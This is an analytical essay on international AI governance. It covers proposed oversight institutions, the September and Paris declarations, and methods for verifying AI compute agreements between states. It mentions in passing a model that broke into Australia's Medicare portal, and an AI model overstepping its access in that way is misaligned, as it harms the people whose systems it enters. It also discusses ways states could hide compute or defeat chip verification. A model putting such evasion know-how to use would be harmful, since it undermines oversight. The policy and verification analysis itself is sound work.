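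## Shared agencies, certified national regulators and coalitions of other states

The September dialogue includes no body that other governments can join. Researchers have proposed arrangements that would give these governments a larger role, from an agency that certifies national regulators to a single laboratory run by many states. The leaders of twenty countries have also asked UN members to consider a new institution. These plans differ in who belongs, which tasks stay national, who decides, and what a state loses by staying out.

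### Certifying regulators

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), under which an International AI Organization would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country met them. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, so national regulators would still license developers and stop dangerous releases.

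Member countries, not the organisation, would impose the penalties. They would refuse to import goods from an uncertified country if AI went into making them, and they could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. A member might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would discourage it from quietly trading with uncertified countries.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards, and in May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law. American officials could put pressure on Mexico's regulator instead of inspecting every Mexican aircraft themselves.

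Certification requires little of governments, since they need not admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, but it becomes difficult when a powerful country does not qualify. The United States relies on a voluntary accord that no federal agency supervises, so an honest assessor would probably refuse to certify the country. Members would then have to turn away American goods made with AI, which could soon mean most American goods.

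The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has faced a similar problem. It keeps a blacklist of countries with weak controls. In February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not add Russia to the blacklist, although Ukraine had asked it to.

The design answers this objection only in part. Because members enforce the rules, the organisation could publish a finding against the United States without having to act on it. But the governments that ran the organisation would also lose trade if they enforced that finding, which would tempt them to approve a weak regulator. The scheme also leaves out military AI, as international aviation rules leave out military aircraft. This makes it easier to join, but a government could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its armed forces.

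### An agency with a chip agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes certification, but with a narrower penalty. He models his proposal on the nuclear system built around the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

National regulators would again carry out most of the oversight. Developers would notify them before a frontier training run, and would later have to argue in writing that the run was acceptably safe. Regulators would also receive reports on the use of large data centres, and could eventually refuse to let a company release a model. An International AI Agency would help harmonise these national systems, monitor them and try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits.

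Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. Customs officers would find this easier to enforce than Trager's import ban, because AI processors are much easier to identify than a car designed with AI. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it.

Belfield thinks the supply chain makes this feasible. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He expects that regulators would need to watch only five to ten developers.

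But the agreement would be weakest against the countries that matter most, China and the United States. China is building its own chip industry. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle cut off the United States, but both depend on it for their security. The threat of being cut off would work best on countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want to host large data centres but cannot make the chips.

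The plan also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. Belfield says his institutions would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms weakened that link or if developers could spread training across many sites.

Belfield answers doubts about politics by arguing that the institutions can grow gradually over years or decades, because existing rules create pressure to close loopholes and stop free riding. The record since 2024 is mixed. The European Commission has gained the enforcement powers it lacked then. But Belfield was also counting on President Biden's executive order, which required American developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

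### One laboratory for the world

Certification leaves the development of frontier models to companies, whereas *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes moving it to an international consortium. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, the same as in the draft superintelligence agreement.

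Every state could join. Members would make cloud providers block large training runs, and would check that other members did the same. They would also stop exporting advanced chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. All members would share the benefits, which might start with medical discoveries, but only vetted scientists could work on the most advanced research, in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore.

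Hausenloy and colleagues want control before training because a model can gain dangerous abilities while developers are still building it. This year's incidents support their argument, since the model that entered Australia's Medicare portal was one OpenAI never planned to release. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that national enforcement needs no new monitoring because cloud providers already track the size of training runs. This is less convincing, because a developer that owns its data centres would be reporting on itself.

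Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's compute limit to fall as developers learn to do more with less compute, since the consortium would try to keep everyone else from reaching a given level of ability. Belfield, by contrast, expects his threshold to rise over time, so that regulators look only at the few largest runs. A rising threshold is much easier for companies to accept, but it would leave more and more developers free to build what had been a frontier model a few years earlier.

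A monopoly could also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They set aside political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with domestic bans. They also give no voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan for the most powerful laboratory in the world.

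### Compute that many states can switch off

Under a 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few monitored sites, develop models there and let member states use them for approved purposes. At first it would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 supervised those industries in France, West Germany and four neighbouring countries. Over time, states would regain control of more of the compute, in shares based partly on population and need, a rule that would appeal much more to India than to the United States.

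The proposal's main novelty is that perhaps 30% of members could together stop the organisation by switching off its computers remotely. With twenty members, six could do this even if Washington and Beijing both objected, whereas at the OSCE one government can prevent the others from acting. If the switch failed, a state with the means could attack the computer sites with missiles, which is one reason the proposal puts them far from cities.

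Six members could also abuse the switch. If hospitals and power companies depended on the organisation's models, a minority could threaten to turn the models off to win an unrelated dispute. The proposal allows a higher threshold, even one above half. That would make blackmail harder, but it would also bring back the danger that too few states would agree to stop a risky project.

The suggested route to this system is more alarming, because France, Britain and the EU would announce in advance that they might respond with increasing force if another state pursued much stronger AI outside a cooperative framework. The author calls this a warning rather than a threat, because it would apply to everyone and come with an offer to cooperate. A government that heard missiles mentioned would probably still see it as a threat. The author accepts that the plan would not fully solve the problems of getting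 states to join, overcoming companies' resistance and concentrating so much power in one place.

### Separate regimes for separate tasks

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, took a different approach in a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs. They would have several bodies, each with its own members. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) describes them:

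- **A scientific panel** would assess the state of AI and its risks for all governments. The UN would convene it, as it does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
- **A Geotechnology Stability Board** would bring national regulators together to look for weaknesses and coordinate the response to an AI crisis. Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which does similar work for the world's banking system.
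- **An arms-control regime** would let the United States, China and their largest technology companies monitor one another, especially their chips and data centres.

This arrangement divides oversight by function, with a different membership for each function, an approach the Carnegie working paper also favoured. A country outside the arms-control regime would lose its say over the limits, but it could still read the panel's reports and call on the board in a crisis.

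Governments have since built something close to the panel in the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The incident channel between the United States and China is a very small step towards the arms-control regime. Nothing like the stability board exists yet, although the Medicare breach was the sort of event it could have handled.

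That uneven progress points to the main weakness, which is that nothing obliges the arms-control regime to act on the panel's warnings. Eurasia Group answers that all the regimes would follow common principles and complement one another. Governments hoped for the same when they divided civilian work in Bosnia among specialists.

Giving companies a place in arms control is also a risk, because they would help police themselves. Eurasia Group compares their role to that of the biggest banks in keeping finance stable. But no commercial bank has a seat on the Financial Stability Board, whose members are public bodies such as central banks and finance ministries.

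### Coalitions without universal membership

Some proposed coalitions would admit states based on their political system or their need. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to secure a clear lead in AI. They would build AI quickly, protect their supply of chips and keep chips away from rivals. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Eventually even their adversaries might prefer to accept the same bargain.

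By Miailhe's estimates, the United States and the EU alone have about 80% of the world's AI compute, so such a coalition could oversee most frontier development. But it would have no inspectors in China. It also faces Ryan's objection that states left outside would carry the risks without any say.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made a more basic criticism in 2024. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so democracies that raced to build it would lose control of it before they could use it against anyone. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) contains a reply of sorts. If democracies deny chips to authoritarian rivals, they gain a few years' lead, which they can use to build AI more carefully. A common legal framework could restrain the race between their own companies.

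This would work only if the leader used its lead to work on safety. The United States has the lead, but so far it has no law requiring it to do so. Amodei also has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors behind, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Belfield has a related plan for a joint project between the American government, its allies and companies, which would start with a pilot and gradually take over the largest training runs. Unlike Amodei, he would pool development itself. Once the project had absorbed rival efforts, it would try to reach agreements with adversaries.

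Researchers at Oxford have published a blueprint for middle powers to develop advanced models together. The plan would appeal to governments that now depend on American or Chinese companies, because a share in a laboratory would give them their own models and people who understand how to test them. States that didn't contribute would lose little, because they could still buy models from other developers.

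Cost is the main difficulty. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The middle powers could reasonably reply that they don't need to match the leaders, because a good model slightly behind the frontier would still reduce their dependence. Such a model would do less for oversight, since running a laboratory in Europe or Canada doesn't give anyone the right to inspect one in California. A new competitor could also intensify the race, unless its owners used it to bargain for a place in an oversight arrangement run by others.

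| Design | Members | Division of work | Who decides | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified regulators | States that meet the standard | States oversee developers, and the organisation assesses states | The organisation certifies and members enforce | Trade in goods made with AI, and possibly chips |
| Belfield's agency | Allies at first, then others | States regulate, and the agency monitors them | The agency certifies | Advanced chips |
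| AGI consortium | Any state | States block large runs, and the consortium develops models | Not settled | Chips and a share of the benefits |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Any willing state | A joint body runs most frontier compute, and states watch it | A strong executive that a minority of members can stop | Access to the best models, and perhaps safety from attack |
| Separate regimes | Different for each body | One body each for science, crises and arms control | Each body separately | A say in that body's work |
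| Coalition of democracies | Democracies and states that support them | Members develop models and coordinate chip controls | The members, with the United States likely to dominate | Chips and a share of the benefits |
| Middle-power laboratory | States that contribute | Members develop models together | The contributors | A share in the models |

### The September call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September, as leaders gathered at the UN in New York. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks for three things:

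1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
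3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Stubb and his prime minister signed for Finland. Some reports mistakenly counted 22 countries. The other 19 countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing.

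Several signatories, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, have leverage over chips or data centres, but the statement doesn't ask them to use it. It asks companies for "mandatory" testing, although only governments can make testing mandatory, and it doesn't commit any signatory to pass a law requiring it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

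The vagueness was partly deliberate. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb would personally like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN. He left its form open because some governments distrust the UN and he wants the United States and China to join. Perhaps for the same reason, the organisers did not ask anyone to slow down. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre also compared the institution to the IAEA.

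The IAEA is a less reassuring model for an AI agency than it sounds, because it mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect nearly every country except those two, which have the leading developers.

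Critics outside government want faster action. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks the EU and the American government could hold developers responsible now under existing laws, including laws against hacking. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that break the rules from its market.

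The EU could do much of this today, but Moldova and Kenya could not, because losing access to their markets would hardly affect a frontier developer. To address the problem of speed, Støre would take the subject to the G7 and G20, which he regards as more focused than the UN. Both are also smaller, and most of the countries that signed his statement belong to neither.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting, mostly by video, with about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers. Their declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the September statement by name. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, six states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September statement. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary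 took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the six.

The Paris Call is more specific than the September statement, and its signatories include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers would agree on a common framework for evaluating models and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They would improve early warnings about serious incidents and consider a dedicated mechanism for cooperation. Developers would let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

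That last commitment could matter a lot to a country like Australia, where the legal position after the Medicare breach was unclear. But it is only a promise to clarify, and Australia has not signed.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. France presented the declaration as the first to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is overstated, because sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Paris text mentions them. The declaration is new in that some governments and companies have promised to work on the same framework, and anyone can check in a year whether that framework exists.

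Britain may take the work further. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are both members. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and according to Aguirre, Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

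### The network of national institutes

The Paris framework would draw on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which already links government institutes that test models. The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

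The institutes have tested models together and divided some of the work. For the launch, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's open-weight models and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity.

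Members also work in pairs and with countries outside the original ten. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* comes from a meeting between the two countries' ministers on 12 November. The ministers committed only to "explore" having the British institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, share their methods for testing models and their knowledge of what advanced AI can do.

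The network is weak as a system of oversight because it cannot demand a model from a developer, order a company to fix one or require a member to report what it finds. The institutes have divided a research programme among themselves, which is easier than dividing responsibility for other countries' safety. Singapore leads on fraud, for example, but that does not mean other governments rely on it to check every new model for fraud.

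Its defenders can answer that common measurement has to come first. If two institutes get different results from the same model, no agency could fairly certify one country's testing and reject another's. Working on testing methods also lets governments cooperate without agreeing on law. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more technical exchanges while stressing that states could monitor models in different ways.

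This is a good reason to keep the network technical, but a technical network does little for countries without an institute of their own. They could read the public repository, if the Paris signatories build it. But the results that would worry them most, such as a finding that a model can break into a power grid, are the ones that developers and larger governments are most likely to withhold as sensitive.

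## Inspecting AI without giving away secrets

A finding that a model can break into a power grid would help an attacker as much as a regulator, and a rival could misuse much of what an inspector sees in a data centre. Governments have faced this problem before. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so.

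### Too little access and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's account, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspectors need enough access that they would probably detect cheating. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more from using the information to attack or race ahead than from keeping the agreement. If detecting cheating requires more access than the second requirement allows, no agreement is possible.

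The minimum depends on how much a state could gain by cheating, and how quickly. If we leave out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a state keeps the agreement when

(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The right side is the expected net gain from cheating in a given period, which is the probability of success (λ) times the gain from success (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left side is the expected loss, where S is the benefit that the other side would withdraw. The state loses S if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then notices, or if inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which they do with probability τ.

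Take an invented case with periods of a month, where S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If secret work has a 10% chance of succeeding each month, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If it has a 20% chance, they need about 88%. Suppose the state can offer four levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it:

| What inspectors see | Chance of detecting cheating in a month | Would their government gain more by exploiting what they learn? |
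|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% | No |
| Chips at declared sites | 25% | No |
| Power and network records | 60% | No |
| Code and model weights | 95% | Yes |

The two governments can agree to inspect power and network records when cheating is slow. But if cheating is fast, no level of access satisfies both sides, because only the code and weights would reassure the inspecting government, and showing those to a rival would mean handing over the model.

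Inspecting AI may be harder than the formula suggests. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone sees when cheating succeeds, but a government that secretly trained a better model could keep quiet about it. Inspectors would then need a higher chance of catching the cheating before it succeeded.

The trade-off is worst where inspectors could see other secrets alongside the thing they have to check. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies this to AI with a comparison that draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. A cluster of AI chips falls between the two. It is easy to see from outside, but someone who measured a training run could also learn the company's trade secrets, how fast a state can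 mobilise its compute, and which sites work for the army.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that the programmes continued, and invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman contrast Iraq's case with the limits on large warships between the world wars, which governments could check by spying, without sending inspectors.

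Their model also implies that if inspections gave nothing away, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That is too hopeful for AI, because it assumes that enough access would make detection certain and that both sides want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the design of inspections matters only once rivals are open to a bargain. As War on the Rocks acknowledges, a leader who expects a small advantage to become permanent has little reason to accept any monitoring. For Washington, this may currently be a bigger obstacle than the risk of revealing secrets.

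### Finding the chips

Two reports review methods of verification, by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from the institute that later drafted the superintelligence treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, and has not yet been formally peer reviewed. Both assume that the cheating party is a government with plenty of money and skill.

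The location of chips is the easiest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors would learn how much compute a country has, but little about its models.

New chips could also report their own location. Each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and its response times would show the maximum distance it could be from each server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The inspectors would learn only a rough location and wouldn't need to enter the building. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and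 Thiergart think that chips will probably need better protection against tampering first.

Export controls may bring some of this sooner. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could have these checks in place in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could also help monitor a future agreement, but Beijing might not accept them for that purpose. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces some Chinese distrust of Western verification technology to 2025, when American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A chip that only reports its location would be easier to accept than one with an off switch. If a device can do both,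 Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch.

After inspectors count the chips at declared sites, they still have to find out whether there are chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. This should work well for chips that have not yet been sold. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to start from what the owners declared, so a state could leave some out of the initial declaration.

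*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an estimate that outsiders can detect a hidden site with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper notes that this estimate comes from a single analysis, which does not show the smallest site they could find, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

Even if the estimate is right, it leaves a lot of room for cheating. At 40% of full speed (an assumed rate), 10,000 H100s would carry out 10^26 operations in about ten months. They would reach 10^24, the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, in about three days. A state with a slightly smaller hidden site could therefore exceed the lower limit before anyone had time to look for the site, while the higher limit would give inspectors most of a year.

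### Checking what a cluster computes

A declared data centre can run a chatbot one week and train a banned model the next. One way to check for this is compute accounting. The operator records every job, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can confirm 95% of them. The other 360,000 chip-hours, again at 40% of full speed, are enough for about 5 × 10^23 operations. The operator could reach 10^24 operations in two months without anyone noticing, but would need about 16 years to reach 10^26.

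Inspectors could check a declared job by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. They would need a cluster that both governments trusted to run the code without leaking it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity the chips used, although power use alone is a poor guide to what the chips were doing.

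Other equipment would watch the chips directly:

- **Features inside the chip** could log what it does. They offer the closest view, but each government would have to trust chips that it did not make, and owners might have to replace insecure ones.
- **Network taps** would copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing machines.
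- **A secure processor next to the chip** could save snapshots of its memory or control which other chips it connects to, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.
- **Bandwidth limits** would let groups of, for example, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but send very little outside. That is enough to answer users' questions, but not for efficient training across many groups, which have to exchange huge numbers of small adjustments to the weights.

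Of these, the bandwidth limit seems the most promising for rivals because inspectors would not need to see any code. But a single group of 128 H100s could still complete a run of 10^24 operations in seven or eight months, so the draft treaty would also need to require smaller groups or regular checks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's inputs and outputs without processors that both sides have to trust. The method produces raw evidence of how the compute was used, and someone would still have to establish from it that the operator had kept to the rules.

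Cryptography could reduce how much inspectors need to see. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data, show another party only the result, and prove that it used the right program and data. A government could then confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without learning how the run worked. In China, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University also argues for such proofs in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, along with records of a model's actions that nobody can secretly alter. The proofs would still cover only the work that a state had chosen to declare.

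Experts broadly agree that the technical methods could work but that most are not ready. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify that data centres were following rules within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues say that states will probably be able to get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that if a treaty were signed now, a pause on training would probably require closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because nobody could yet prove that an open data centre was only serving customers. That would make an agreement very expensive, which is a good reason to develop the tools before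 anyone needs them.

### Testing models

A test is useful only if the developer hands over the same model that customers use. Inspectors could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models' weights. The test could run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then test the model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions, which matters when a question, such as one about making a virus, is itself dangerous.

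Simple ways to inspect AI without revealing secrets should be available soon, according to Scher and Thiergart, but current chips may not keep out a determined government. They also warn that the science of testing models is still immature. Even a perfectly secure test can miss a dangerous ability because nobody thought to test for it, or because the model behaves differently when it works as an agent. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general. Inspectors may prove that a model scores below a threshold without knowing whether models below that threshold are safe.

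The test results would also be sensitive. If American inspectors found that a Chinese model was unusually good at attacking power grids, the US government would learn about both a danger and a Chinese weapon. The two governments might therefore agree to share only whether a model passed, at least until one failed.

### Asking people

Governments can already learn from people about things that machines miss. Baker and colleagues list three sources: employees who report violations, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any of these could expose a hidden data centre, a false record or a fake test.

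Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Iraq supports the more cautious view. It hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, which is not something an inspection system can rely on.

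Secret training runs are also more likely to be reported in some countries than in others. An American engineer can report one to Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer who did the same might go to prison. Protecting whistleblowers, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends, would therefore expose more American cheating than Chinese cheating unless Beijing allowed its engineers to speak to inspectors in private, and Washington would presumably notice this imbalance.

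Interviews can also leak more than a machine would, since a researcher who explains why a training run was legal may have to explain how it worked. Intelligence services avoid that problem because they don't need permission. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence to others.

### The chance of finding a hidden site

Suppose a state hides a data centre, and chip records, satellite images and whistleblowers each have a 20% chance of exposing it. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.8^3, or about 51%, so the chance of detection is about 49%.

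The three methods are unlikely to be independent. A state that bought its chips from smugglers, put them in a building that already used a lot of electricity and staffed it with soldiers would make all three less likely to work. Suppose half of all hidden sites are so well concealed that no method can find them, and each method has a 40% chance of finding any other site. Each method still has a 20% chance on average, but the three together would find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^3), or about 39%, of hidden sites. Adding three more methods that miss the same half would raise this to 48%, compared with 74% if all six were independent. The share found could not exceed 50% however many such methods were added.

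Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". This seems reasonable for declared data centres, where a faulty power meter does not make an employee less likely to talk. It is more doubtful for hidden sites, where power meters and network taps fail together because nobody has installed them. A new method is most valuable if it works where the others fail, even if its average chance of success is low.

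Using more methods also produces more false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If each of three methods wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one method will wrongly accuse it about 14% of the time. Inspectors would want to look more closely after each alarm, and the accused state would have to reveal more to clear itself.

Somebody then has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and no calculation can settle that. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes. An AI agreement might similarly have to cover only the training runs that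 inspectors can reliably find and leave out small ones.

### Research that both sides could trust

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two governments could check each other's AI commitments. It was published on 24 November 2026 by authors from China, the United States and other countries. The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation and aims to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways of checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

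Turning goals into checkable claims is very important for these two governments. An inspector cannot confirm Xi's principle that AI must remain under human control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a claim an inspector could check, that certain compute is running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo develops verification technology and so has a stake in the subject, but the example is good.

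As a next step, Shih and colleagues look at how the two countries could carry out research on verification that both would trust. They caution that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take further research, testing, and discussion with officials and companies. The paper is evidence that scholars from the two countries can agree on a framework, but it does not commit either government. The September agreements include no verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

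The governments could use their dialogue to start this work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they prepare verification measures there, and that countries with national AI institutes build up their technical capacity together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) also describes verification as a suitable subject for joint research between rivals.

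The main objection to joint research is that it teaches the other side something. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. It considers joint work on subjects such as risk management safer. The risk of losing that lead is a strong argument against sharing training methods, but a weaker one against designing a power meter or a tamper-proof case together. Some verification research does come close to the secrets, because recognising a training run from its network traffic requires knowing what efficient training looks like, so the two sides could start with the tamper-proof case.

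### Who should inspect

**Rivals could inspect each other**, as NATO and Warsaw Pact officers inspected each other's tanks. Each government would trust its own inspectors, who would have every reason to be thorough. They would also have every reason to look for things outside the agreement, and a Chinese inspector who spent a week in an American laboratory would almost certainly remember what was on the whiteboards. This risk is small when inspectors count chips but very large when they check code.

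**A neutral state or agency** would have less reason to steal secrets for a rival, and it could warn countries that have nothing to offer in an exchange of inspections. Such a body can combine many methods, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's nuclear material accounting, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, but warns that comparisons with existing regimes have significant limits. One limit is that nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, while training a model leaves no similar traces.

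Formal neutrality may not be enough. The inspectors in Iraq worked for a United Nations commission, but Saddam still believed that the Americans would benefit from what the inspectors saw. A neutral agency would also hold secrets from both sides, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

A worldwide agency would also struggle to find staff. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the main American centre for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has almost $90 million. In China, many of the best experts work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Britain could supply good inspectors, but Beijing would probably see them as American allies. Singapore might be acceptable to both the United States and China, but it could hardly staff the agency alone.

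**Mixed teams could use equipment the two sides had built together.** American and Chinese engineers would agree on the design of a monitoring device, and each side could take apart a random sample of the finished devices to look for hidden functions. A Chinese and an American inspector would then install a device together. If the device could send out only the agreed measurements, it would matter much less who the inspectors were.

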